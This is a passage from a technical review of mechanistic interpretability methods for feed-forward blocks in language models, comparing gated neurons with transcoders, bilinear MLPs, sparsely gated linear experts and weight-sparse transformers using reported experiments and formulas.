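where $r$ is the frozen divisor of the normalisation step. The first term is the source's contribution through the gate and the second is its contribution through the up reading. A single connection weight adds them together. Reporting the two terms separately would require almost no extra computation, and it would show which connections to examine with a gate-only intervention.

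Descriptions of individual neurons add further uncertainty. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 addition problems and looked for neurons whose contribution depends on the last digit of the answer. They found at least one for each of the ten digits. For example, the contribution of neuron 10677 in layer 21 almost perfectly separates sums ending in 1 from all others. As a control, they repeated the search for remainders after division by other numbers and found almost none except for divisors of 10, which makes it unlikely that the search was picking up noise.

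Neuron 10677's negative activations are automatically described as responses to "and" before lists. Another neuron contributes to sums ending in 7, but its description mentions years such as 2017. Like other labels based on top examples, these descriptions miss what the neurons contribute to the output, so a circuit's labels could be misleading even if it contains the right neurons.

*ADAG* reduces this problem by describing neurons from their contributions on the task itself. A description's score is the correlation between the actual contributions and those a language model predicts from the description. On the hand-made groups for the Dallas question, descriptions written by a language model averaged 0.77 for the inputs that drive a group and 0.81 for its effects on the output. A human expert's descriptions averaged 0.78 and 0.65. The language model had an advantage because it could submit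 the best of 20 attempts. A high score also shows only that a description predicts the attribution scores, so any errors the frozen gates and the halving rule introduce into those scores can carry over into the description.

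## Comparing neurons with learned sparse replacements

Circuits of neurons are hard to interpret because neurons can be polysemantic and because the effect of one gated neuron on another changes with the input. Researchers developed transcoders to avoid both problems. A transcoder is a second network that learns to produce the feed-forward block's output from the same input, using units that are mostly inactive and have fixed connections to each other.

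### How a transcoder works

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, tested the idea on ungated models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Their transcoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The feature reads along its encoder $e_i$, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and writes along its decoder $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. This is just an ungated ReLU block, but a much wider one, and its training minimises

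$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term of the training loss trains the replacement to imitate the original block. The second is proportional to the sum of the feature activations, so it pushes most features to zero at any position. With enough features, each one can ideally specialise in a single concept.

The connections are what Dunefsky and colleagues cared about most. Ignoring the rescaling of the stream, feature $i$ in one layer contributes

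$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

to the input of feature $j$ in a later layer at the same position. Only $z_i$ depends on the text. If the dot product is 0.4, an activation of 5 always adds 2. The same write into a gated neuron could raise its activation, lower it or do nothing, depending on $g$ and $u$. A transcoder still has a nonlinearity, but it is confined to the encoder's threshold, so one can read the connection from the weights.

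The same trick shows which tokens a feature responds to. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the tokens with the highest dot products included "kowski", "zyk" and "chenko", which suggests that the feature detects Polish and similar surnames. In a blind comparison on a larger model, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and in 38 of 50 features from a sparse autoencoder, a similar network that reconstructs its own input. That difference is too small to favour either method.

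Neurons were considered harder to interpret than learned sparse features. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) cites earlier tests in which sparse autoencoder features scored much better than neurons, even when the researchers kept only the most active neurons.

### Cross-layer transcoders

The best-known use of transcoders is Anthropic's work on circuits in 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, let each feature read at one layer and write to the output of that layer's block and all later ones. Their cross-layer transcoder approximates the output of layer $\ell$ as

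$$\hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$. If several blocks in a row write the same thing, one feature can stand for all of them, which makes circuits shorter. The activation function is JumpReLU, which returns zero below a learned threshold and leaves larger values alone.

"Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models" trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a companion paper used them to study planning, multilingual processing and jailbreaks. In a smaller 18-layer model, transcoders replaced every feed-forward block. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts, from a set that excluded very easy predictions.

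To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back as separate terms and freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors. The result, called an attribution graph, reproduces the original output exactly. They note that the model may still reach that output in a different way, so they also perturb features and check whether the effects agree with the graph. They found that connections read directly from the weights were often harder to interpret than the graph for one prompt, because many features have nonzero dot products that mean little.

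Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, apply the method to gated models. Qwen3-14B continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", and the graph contains features for "accountant", the word that comes next. Zeroing such features made "an" less likely on prompts where models had chosen it correctly. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where models had failed to choose it, while multiplying random features did not help. The effects on prompts that required "a" were close to zero, perhaps because "a" is the default.

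### A threshold in place of a product

A transcoder feature has no gate. It measures the input along one direction and subtracts a threshold, whereas a gated neuron multiplies two readings.

A neuron with gate weight (1, 0) and up weight (0, 1) has an activation of 3.52 at the input (2, 2) and 8.57 at (3, 3). A feature that computes $3.57\max(0,\,p-1.84)$, where $p$ is the length of the input's projection onto the diagonal, matches both values. But (4, 0) has the same projection as (2, 2), so the feature outputs 3.52 there too, while the neuron outputs zero because the input's dot product with the up weight is zero.

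Other features could cancel the error, but each extra active feature adds to the sparsity penalty. The approximation also needs a second feature for the neuron's negative activations, since a ReLU feature can only add its decoder vector, not subtract it. A threshold on one direction may work well where the two readings are about equal in size, as they probably are for most strong activations. It should do worse where one reading is large and the other small, because it can't reproduce the gate's effect on those inputs.

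### Using the neurons themselves

An alternative is to make the original neurons sparse. Shabalin and Piotrowski split the neurons by sign, then keep only the $k$ largest activations at each position, with $k$ between 32 and 128. The down weights serve as decoders, so the pruned block is a narrow transcoder that needs no extra training.

Without the trained linear map mentioned earlier, the neuron-based replacement performs badly. In Gemma 3 4B, its squared error was larger than that of always predicting the average output, probably because this model normalises each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. The map brings the replacement's KL divergence below that of transcoders, both in Gemma 3 4B and in other models. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons worse on both KL divergence and reconstruction, but they did not use such a map.

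Adding a second matrix, applied directly to the block's input, removed the neurons' remaining disadvantage in reconstruction but did not improve predictions, as measured by KL divergence. The second matrix functions as a linear surrogate, so adding a linear path is enough to close the reconstruction gap without better units.

This comparison isn't entirely fair to transcoders, which are normally trained only to match the block's output, not to minimize KL divergence. A skip transcoder, the kind that *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* recommends, also has a linear path from the input. Training a skip transcoder on KL divergence too would show how much of the advantage comes from the neurons.

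### Many transcoder features are neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the directions that transcoders learn with those of the original neurons. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine above a cutoff, usually 0.7, with the same neuron. They compare the encoder with the neuron's effective reading direction for one sign, and the decoder with its down weight. This test is demanding, since in Gemma 3 4B the highest cosine between a random direction and any of a layer's 20,480 reading directions would be below 0.1.

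Both the encoder and the decoder must match for a feature to correspond to a neuron. In a sample of 301 features whose decoders closely matched a neuron, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how well the neuron's activation predicted when the feature fired, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median score was 0.22 for features with encoder cosines between 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.96 for those with encoder cosines between 0.7 and 0.85.

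The next table shows how much of the activity in some of the 13 public transcoders comes from neuron features. The last column covers a single layer and uses a looser cutoff of 0.6.

| Model | First half of layers | Second half | Two-thirds of the way through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 27% | 48% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 53% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12% | 43% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% | 83% |
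| Qwen3 1.7B | 26% | 14% | 47% |
| Qwen3 14B | 46% | 55% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 2B, cross-layer | 43% | 35% | 49% |

Across all 13 transcoders, neuron features supply an average of 14% to 59% of activations in the second half of the layers, and the average exceeds 50% in seven. The result depends heavily on the choice of layer and cutoff. The increase with depth is more consistent, appearing in 11 of the 13. In Gemma 3 4B, the share climbs from nearly zero in the earliest layers to over half from the middle of the model onwards.

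These features are a much smaller share of the transcoder's full set, only 7% in the second half of Gemma 3 4B. They dominate because they fire more than ten times as often as other features on average. They are also common in circuits. In attribution graphs from nine transcoders, they made up at least 38% of the features in the last third of the layers, but no more than about a third in the first third.

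Transcoders trained on late layers often learn features that copy the original neurons. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a typical copy fires about a third as often as its neuron is among the 32 most active, so it may pick out a more specific part of what the neuron responds to.

### A test with arithmetic

Addition in Llama-3.1-8B is a useful test because Feucht and colleagues had already traced much of it to 28 neurons in layer 18. Zeroing those neurons reduced accuracy from about 94% to 24%. In a public transcoder for the same layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write into the same subspace as the neurons, and removing all 87 reduced accuracy to 31%.

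Sixty-three of the 87 have decoders that closely match one of the neurons. Removing only these 63 lowered accuracy to 75%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that those 24 are probably artefacts of incomplete training.

In their own measurements, however, accuracy is 75% without the 63 and 31% without both the 63 and the 24, so the 24 must matter when the 63 are missing. Testing the 24 alone could not have revealed this. They may partly duplicate what the 63 do.

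### Comparing Jacobians

Two functions can have the same output at a point and still respond differently when the input changes. The Jacobian describes this response. It is a matrix of derivatives, in which each entry gives the rate at which one output number changes with one input number. For a gated block and a transcoder, the Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{MLP}}(x)=\sum_i w_{\text{down},i}\,(\nabla a_i)^{\top},\qquad J_{\text{TC}}(x)=\sum_{i\ \text{active}}d_i\,e_i^{\top}$$

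Each term is the product of a write direction and a read direction. In the gated block, the read direction changes with the input, whereas in the transcoder each feature's term is fixed and is either present or absent.

Shabalin and Piotrowski treated each Jacobian as one long vector and computed the cosine between them. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine was about 0.3 for the full transcoder. It was the same with only the neuron features kept, and about 0.05 with only the other features kept. The pattern was similar across late layers in the 4B, 12B and 27B models, except that the other features scored higher in the last few layers. Pruned neurons, with no correction, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders.

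So the remaining features help the transcoder match the block's output, but we apparently learn little from them about how the block responds to small changes.

The neurons' lead here is less impressive than it looks, because the Jacobian of the pruned block consists of terms copied from the Jacobian of the full block, which made a high score likely. The cosine also counts directions along which real inputs barely vary. Training does not constrain a transcoder's slope in directions along which the training data never varies, so a transcoder could score poorly and still predict the effect of every realistic change. Weighting the directions by how much real inputs vary along them would make a better test, as would intervening on the features, which Shabalin and Piotrowski did not do systematically.

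There are independent reasons to worry about faithfulness, though. A toy model on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, based on the absolute value function, which two ReLU neurons can compute exactly, provides cases where a transcoder works by a different mechanism. Repeated training data is one cause. If one complicated input comes up often enough, the transcoder can be sparser if it memorises that input with one feature instead of computing the answer with several. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that such shortcuts may fail on unfamiliar data, and describes a proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, which penalises differences between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original layer during training.

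Cross-layer transcoders can also hide intermediate steps in a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) studies a toy model with a known multi-step circuit and finds that a cross-layer transcoder can reproduce its behaviour with a sum of one-step circuits. Sparsity penalties can encourage this because skipping a step requires one fewer feature. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary. In two public cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features that write more to later layers tend to be less like any neuron, which is consistent with this concern. Hidden steps matter a great deal for questions such as whether a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas identifies Texas before it answers Austin.

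### Where transcoders do better

Transcoders have a clear advantage with specific phrases. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", Shabalin and Piotrowski searched the first six layers for the unit that best distinguished the phrase from text with only one of its words in the right place. They then checked whether the text that activated this unit most strongly contained the phrase.

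In Gemma 3 4B, this was true for 75.6% of phrases when the unit was a transcoder feature, and for none when the unit was a neuron. There were far more transcoder features than neurons to choose from, but that can't explain a gap this large.

How a transcoder is trained seems to matter as much as using one at all. In Qwen3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a transcoder trained so that subsets of its features must also work without the rest, 2.6% for an ordinary transcoder, and 0.6% for neurons. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, reached 20.1% using the neurons in its routed experts, without a transcoder. The poor result for neurons may therefore apply mainly to dense models, which have only one feed-forward block per layer.

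Dense models represent the phrases across several neurons rather than in single ones. A simple classifier using eight neurons from one layer of Gemma 3 4B recognised them with an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. On 113 broader tasks, such as detecting sentiment or toxicity, the best single neuron beat the best single transcoder feature on average in every model tested, by 0.01 to 0.07 in AUC. However, a high classifier score doesn't show what a neuron mainly responds to, because a neuron can help to detect a concept and still respond most strongly to something else.

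An example from Gemma 3 4B suggests why transcoder features stay easier to interpret than neurons at weaker activations. When the model translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "ted". One of Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders has features whose strongest examples contain only "red". The decoder of one such feature has a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the first neuron's direction and 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons. The feature seems to represent a real combination of neurons that we would miss by examining any one of them alone, though this is one hand-picked case.

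For whole circuits, the result depends on which transcoder one uses. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes only through features, avoiding the error terms. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's public Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than pruned neurons, but the TopK transcoders in the same comparison did not. (A TopK transcoder keeps a fixed number of its largest activations.)

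### Improvements in late 2026

Newer training methods have made cross-layer transcoders more accurate. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows each token 360 active features, chosen jointly across the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, so the number per layer can vary. This reduced the unexplained variance to 27.1%, from 32.2% for a JumpReLU version with 452 active features, and raised the replacement score from 0.589 to 0.617. Most of the reconstruction gain comes from fixing the total number of active features, since a version with exactly ten per layer already reached 27.6%. Letting the number vary by layer mattered more for the replacement score, which was only 0.577 with ten per layer.

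These results do not change the comparison with neurons. The new method improves reconstruction, where transcoders were already stronger than neurons with a simple correction, and Zhuo and colleagues do not compare it with neurons or test KL divergence or Jacobians. With ten features per layer, over 40% of the variance in the middle layers (15 to 19) was unexplained, and the new method lowered this by less than two percentage points. Doubling the number of features reduces the unexplained variance by about 11%, so halving it would take roughly 75 times as many features if the trend continued.

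Learned sparse replacements also take a lot of compute to train, though less than they used to. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for the small model Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 graphics processors. Neurons need no further training, except for the correction matrix if one wants a full replacement.

The case for transcoders is even weaker in mixture-of-experts models. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, and a transcoder with 262,144 features reproduced only about a quarter of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend against transcoders less than four times as wide as the block, which in practice rules out transcoders for these models.

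### Choosing between them

Neurons are better than transcoders for studying gates, because a transcoder has no gates. They are also easier to intervene on, since each neuron exists in the model's weights. For example, Shabalin and Piotrowski multiplied the down weights of 41 neurons connected with expressions of distress in Gemma 3 27B by −4. The share of conversations that a language model rated as distressed fell from 66% to 31%, and scores on two general benchmarks did not change.

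| Question or setting | Start with | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does a gate cause this output? | Neurons | Only neurons have separate gate and up readings |
| How do late layers of a dense model produce an answer? | Neurons, split by sign, about 64 per position | Many transcoder features there are copies of neurons |
| Where do early layers detect a specific phrase? | A wide transcoder | Single neurons almost never specialise in one phrase |
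| What does a neuron with several meanings contribute here? | Both | A feature may isolate one meaning by combining neurons |
| Which intermediate steps does the model take? | Neurons or per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer features can skip steps |
| What happens inside a mixture-of-experts layer? | Neurons | Current transcoders are too narrow |

The depth at which neurons become the better starting point varies between models, so it is worth measuring. Comparing each active feature's encoder and decoder with the neurons in its layer takes little computation. If a feature matches a neuron, one can switch to the neuron and test its gate directly. If it doesn't, the feature needs stronger evidence before one includes it in a circuit. Changing it in the original model should have the predicted effect, and it should reappear when one retrains the transcoder from a different random initialization.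 Features that match neurons reappear far more reliably than the others.

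## Training blocks whose weights can be read directly

Transcoders leave the original model unchanged and imitate it imperfectly. Some researchers instead change the feed-forward block before training, so that its weights are easier to analyse without a second network. The simplest change is to remove the SiLU, which leaves a bilinear block:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=W_{\text{down}}\big[(Wx)\odot(Vx)\big]$$

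Here $W$ and $V$ replace the gate and up matrices. Swapping them doesn't change the output, so neither matrix is more of a gate than the other.

### Every output is a quadratic form

A bilinear neuron with reading weights $w$ and $v$ has the activation

$$(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)=x^{\top}(wv^{\top})\,x$$

Each entry of the matrix $wv^{\top}$ is the weight on the product of two input entries. Entries (1, 2) and (2, 1) both multiply $x_1x_2$, so only their sum affects the activation. Replacing both entries in each such pair with their average gives a symmetric matrix, $\tfrac12(wv^{\top}+vw^{\top})$, that produces the same activation.

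Now choose a direction $d$ in the block's output, such as the one that raises the score of a particular token. The amount that the block writes along $d$ is a weighted sum over neurons:

$$d\cdot\mathrm{MLP}(x)=x^{\top}Qx,\qquad Q=\sum_i (d\cdot w_{\text{down},i})\,\tfrac12\big(w_iv_i^{\top}+v_iw_i^{\top}\big)$$

An eigenvector of $Q$ is a direction that $Q$ stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor (negative if the direction flips). A symmetric matrix always has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors $e_k$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_k$. If each $e_k$ has length 1, then

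$$x^{\top}Qx=\sum_k\lambda_k\,(e_k\cdot x)^2$$

Each eigenvector is an input pattern that raises the output if its eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if negative. The patterns' contributions add up exactly to the output. If the input has 512 dimensions, there are at most 512 patterns for each output direction, however many neurons the block has.

For example, the neuron used earlier to illustrate double checking has weights $w=(1,0)$ and $v=(0,1)$. Its symmetric matrix has zeros on the diagonal and ½ elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are +½ with eigenvector $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and −½ with eigenvector $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Describing the neuron by these sum and difference directions is exact for every input, whereas the same description of a SwiGLU neuron with an open gate is approximate.

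| Input | Contribution of (1, 1)/√2 | Contribution of (1, −1)/√2 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (2, −2) | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| (−2, −2) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The last row shows what is lost by removing the SiLU. A SwiGLU neuron with the same weights would have an activation of only 0.48 at (−2, −2), because its gate would be nearly shut. A bilinear neuron can multiply two signals, but it has no closed state because it responds identically to $x$ and $-x$.

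### A few patterns for each digit

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) applied this decomposition to trained networks in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*. They credit the idea to a 2023 note by their co-author Sharkey, who argued that bilinear layers are easier to interpret because linear algebra describes them completely.

Their image classifiers had one bilinear block and learned to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. For the digit 5, the two patterns with the largest positive eigenvalues match the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions. The next two match the bottom of the digit. The negative patterns are less intuitive, but one is an upward curve in the top right, where a 5 has its horizontal stroke. Most of the 512 eigenvalues are close to zero, and keeping only a handful of patterns for each digit reduced accuracy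 by about 0.01%. The top patterns were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

The patterns can also reveal how a network will fail. When Pearce and colleagues trained a network without adding noise to the images, the top eigenvectors put weight on stray pixels near the edge, a sign of overfitting. They then used eigenvectors to construct masks, without further training or running the network. Adding a mask to an image made the network more likely to classify it as a chosen digit. The masks reduced accuracy more than shuffled versions did, which is good evidence that the network uses these patterns.

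### Bilinear language models

A middle block in a language model mostly produces output for later blocks to use, so it's less obvious which output directions to analyse. Pearce and colleagues took the directions from sparse autoencoders trained on the block's output. In a six-layer model trained on simple children's stories, they examined a feature that promotes words such as "good" and "safe" after a negation such as "not".

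This feature has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, and works much like the two-dimensional example. One axis represents negation and the other represents a prediction of negative words such as "bad". Either signal alone activates both patterns about equally, so the patterns' contributions cancel. When both signals are present, the positive pattern dominates and the feature activates. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit.

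In three language models with up to 335 million parameters, two patterns were enough to predict most features' activations with a correlation above 0.75. A correlation of 0.75 still leaves 44% of the variance unexplained, so two patterns only roughly summarize a typical feature. These correlations cover only positions where the feature is active, and correlations elsewhere were generally lower.

Relying on sparse autoencoders weakens the claim that this method works from the weights alone. When Pearce and colleagues trained an autoencoder 16 times as long, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's reconstruction quality changed by only about 10%. How simple a block's features look can therefore depend heavily on how the autoencoder, a separate network, was trained.

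Bilinear models perform slightly worse than SwiGLU models, at least at small sizes. With about 30 million parameters and equal training data, the loss was 1.337 for a bilinear model and 1.321 for a SwiGLU model, a difference of about 1.6% in perplexity. Shazeer's results imply a similar gap of 1.2%. With equal training time, the losses were almost the same, 1.337 and 1.336, though faster code for SwiGLU could restore the gap.

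### What followed

Researchers can also compare two bilinear networks without running them on data. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses the weights to calculate a score for how similar the networks' outputs would be on average over random, normally distributed inputs. The score is 1 only if the networks compute the same function up to a positive factor.

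A test of this measure used an image classifier with a backdoor, trained to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. Comparing outputs on clean images missed the change, but the weight-based score detected it and traced it to the output for 9. However, random inputs look little like real ones, so a low score may come from differences that never matter in practice. In transformers, the method also requires replacing the softmax in attention with products, and the language experiment used a model with only two layers.

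*CP-MLPs* (2026) uses tensors to describe bilinear, squared ReLU and SwiGLU blocks in one notation. It distinguishes blocks whose neurons use the same reading weight twice from those whose neurons use two separate reading weights. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) warns that editing the weights of an ordinary network to suppress one behaviour can disrupt others.

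This is still a small field. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) discusses only three substantive works on interpretability, including the study by Pearce and colleagues.

### Sparsely gated linear neurons

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, describes a block that does have an off state. It selects a few neurons from a very large pool and ignores the others:

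$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_{i\in S(x)} g_i\,(w_{\text{up},i}\cdot x)\,w_{\text{down},i}$$

$S(x)$ is the set of selected neurons and $g_i$ is the selection score of neuron $i$. To compute the scores, the block compresses $x$ to 128 numbers and compares the result with two lists of keys. Each neuron is assigned a pair of keys, one from each list, and its score is the sum of the two keys' match scores. In the largest configuration, two lists of 112 keys are enough to rank a pool of 12,544 (112 × 112) neurons. The block has 16 of these pools and selects the eight highest-scoring neurons from each, so it uses 128 of about 200,000 neurons at each position.

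Schug applies no nonlinear function to the neurons or their scores, so the block is a linear map when the scores are held fixed. Schug treats each such map as a circuit. But the scores are also linear functions of $x$. As long as the same neurons remain selected, each one multiplies two linear functions of $x$, as a bilinear neuron does, so the block is quadratic in $x$. The selection step contains only the switching between neurons, not this quadratic nonlinearity.

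Schug compared this design with GELU, SwiGLU and mixture-of-experts blocks, and with PEER, an earlier design that also uses single neurons as experts. The models had up to 4 billion parameters and were compared at four levels of training compute, with compute held equal within each level. Expert-based models did better than dense ones, and Schug reports that the new block improved perplexity across the compute levels.

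The ablations at the highest level are more surprising:

| Version of the block | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Linear neurons | 18.19 |
| Linear neurons, PEER's selection method | 18.30 |
| Swish (SiLU) added to each neuron | 20.64 |
| GELU added to each neuron | 20.84 |
| ReLU added to each neuron | 21.09 |

Adding a nonlinear function raised perplexity by 13% to 16%. One possible reason is that a function such as ReLU sets a selected neuron to zero whenever its up reading is negative, which wastes one of the few available places.

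The main drawback is memory use, since a sparse model can have many more parameters than a dense one for the same compute. Schug also cautions that the sparse model may take longer to train at equal compute, because current hardware is much better suited to dense blocks.

The interpretability study used a four-layer model trained on children's stories. Schug gave the model prompts such as "The turtle was", which should continue with "slow", and replaced the selection scores with those from a prompt about a different noun. Schug left the selected neurons' input vector unchanged at that step, so this is a gate-only intervention. Its effect is 0 if the gap between the model's scores for the two nouns' adjectives stays the same, and 1 if it matches the gap for the other noun's prompt.

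The effects were moderate. Replacing the scores at the noun had more effect than replacing them at "was", which suggests that the model retrieves the fact when it reads the noun. The second layer had the largest effect of any single layer, but replacing the scores in all four had a much larger effect.

Part of this effect could come from general damage, because an intervention that only weakens "slow" also narrows the gap. Scores from a third, unrelated noun would provide a control. Keeping the scores but changing the vector that the neurons read would show how much the up readings contribute.

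The selection remains largely unexplained. Schug searched for positions with similar scores and found that the scores for "dog" resemble those for other animals, while the scores for "wore" do not obviously resemble any others. This shows where the model uses similar sets of neurons, but not which property of the input caused their selection. The weights show what makes one neuron outrank another, but to be selected, a neuron has to outrank nearly all of the thousands of others in its pool. Neurons that share a key also tend to be selected together, so some of the grouping comes from the design.

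### Transformers with very few weights

In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) kept the neurons' formula unchanged but removed most of their connections. Their models resemble GPT-2 and have ungated GELU blocks, but the researchers set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

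They trained these models on Python code and looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same training loss. For example, the circuit that closes a string with the correct quotation mark has only nine connections. One neuron in the first feed-forward block detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double quotation marks. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

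Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text. If this explanation is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error in the full sparse model, and also in dense models of similar ability. I find this correct prediction of a failure on new inputs more convincing than the circuit's small size.

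Small circuits can be misleading, because pruning can find them even for tasks the model had no reason to learn. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the size advantage but then applied the pruning method to the nonsense task of predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. Pruning found a circuit that was over 95% accurate with about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she".

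Drori also ran pruning 100 times on prompts with two names, where the pronoun should match the first. The names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many runs found only this shortcut. It fails when both names have the same gender, but the full model was right on 81% of those prompts. Drori replaced removed activations with zero and says that using averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful circuits. These results are a problem for the pruning method, but not necessarily for sparse training.

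Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, explain one weight at a time, so they don't have to choose a task. A language model writes a rule for when a weight matters, and they test the rule on new text by removing the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. Rules passed for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from the model of Gao and colleagues. In Drori's two story models, the rate was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one.

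Sparsity therefore helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no such explanation. Some may have explanations that the rules can't express, since the rules cover only nearby tokens. Even a successful rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes.

Gao and colleagues also estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as equally capable dense models, and they consider sparse models unlikely ever to match frontier models. A blog post about the project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes having to train a new model as a downside accepted for the sake of clean circuits.

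### From a readable model to an existing one

A readable model doesn't by itself explain an existing one, because two networks can produce the same outputs by different methods. Restrictions on the weights may favour a method that an unrestricted network wouldn't learn.

For example, entrants in a public interpretability challenge had to work out how an image classifier assigned its labels. The labels depended on whether an image was similar to one particular handwritten 1 or to its negative. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same classification task, and its largest eigenvector revealed this rule. But their method doesn't work on the original network, so they learned how the new network solves the task, not how the original does. The task also suited a bilinear block unusually well, since squaring a reading gives the same result for a pattern and its negative.

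They also tried converting an existing model, TinyLlama-1.1B. Over 120 million tokens, they gradually lowered $\kappa$ in $g\,\sigma(\kappa g)$ from 1 (SiLU) to 0, where the function is $g/2$ and the block is bilinear. They then trained for another 280 million tokens. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, which is about 5% higher perplexity, and the gap was still shrinking. That is a small increase for a single attempt. But the converted model's gates can no longer close, so it must do anything TinyLlama did by closing them in some other way.

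Another option is to approximate the trained block without changing the model. The quadratic approximations in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* have the same form as a bilinear block, so they have eigenvectors too. These eigenvectors describe the approximation, so they don't explain any switching it misses.

Gao and colleagues connected a sparse model to an existing dense one by training them with "bridges", which translate the activations of each model into those of the other. They changed a sparse channel that represents the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which made that model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. These experiments show that the dense model responds to the translated signal, but not that it computes the signal in the same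 way as the sparse model.

In 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, described a replacement that, like a transcoder, learns to imitate an existing block:

$$\sum_t \phi(r_t\cdot x-b_t)\,U_tV_t\,x$$

Each matrix $U_tV_t$ is a linear transform, and the activation function $\phi$ turns it on or off depending on how well $x$ matches the direction $r_t$. A transform of rank 32 is equivalent to 32 gated neurons that share one gate. The replacement can therefore use one transform to represent structure that a transcoder splits into separate features. For addition, Lindsey and colleagues found transcoder features for individual sums such as 6 + 9, whereas one transform could in principle handle many sums.

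In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest mixtures reproduced the middle block better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. In another model, the mixtures' Jacobians were also closer to those of the original blocks. However, the comparisons count active units, and a mixture and a transcoder with the same number of active units are not necessarily equally simple, because one transform can have a rank of up to 512, while a transcoder feature has rank 1. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) proposes a similar mixture in which the transforms share parameters, so each can have full rank.

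The original model loses no performance, but the replacement is an approximation, and it makes circuit diagrams harder to use. The conditions that activate a transform are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. For example, one transform responds to full stops and another to Spanish text. A transform's effect is harder to determine. Lindsey and colleagues tried to read it from the weights by finding which input features most strongly affect which output features through the transform, but the results were difficult to interpret. They had more success with graphs for individual prompts, though some transforms in those graphs seemed redundant. In one case, a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform.

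## Checking whether circuits recur across training runs and models

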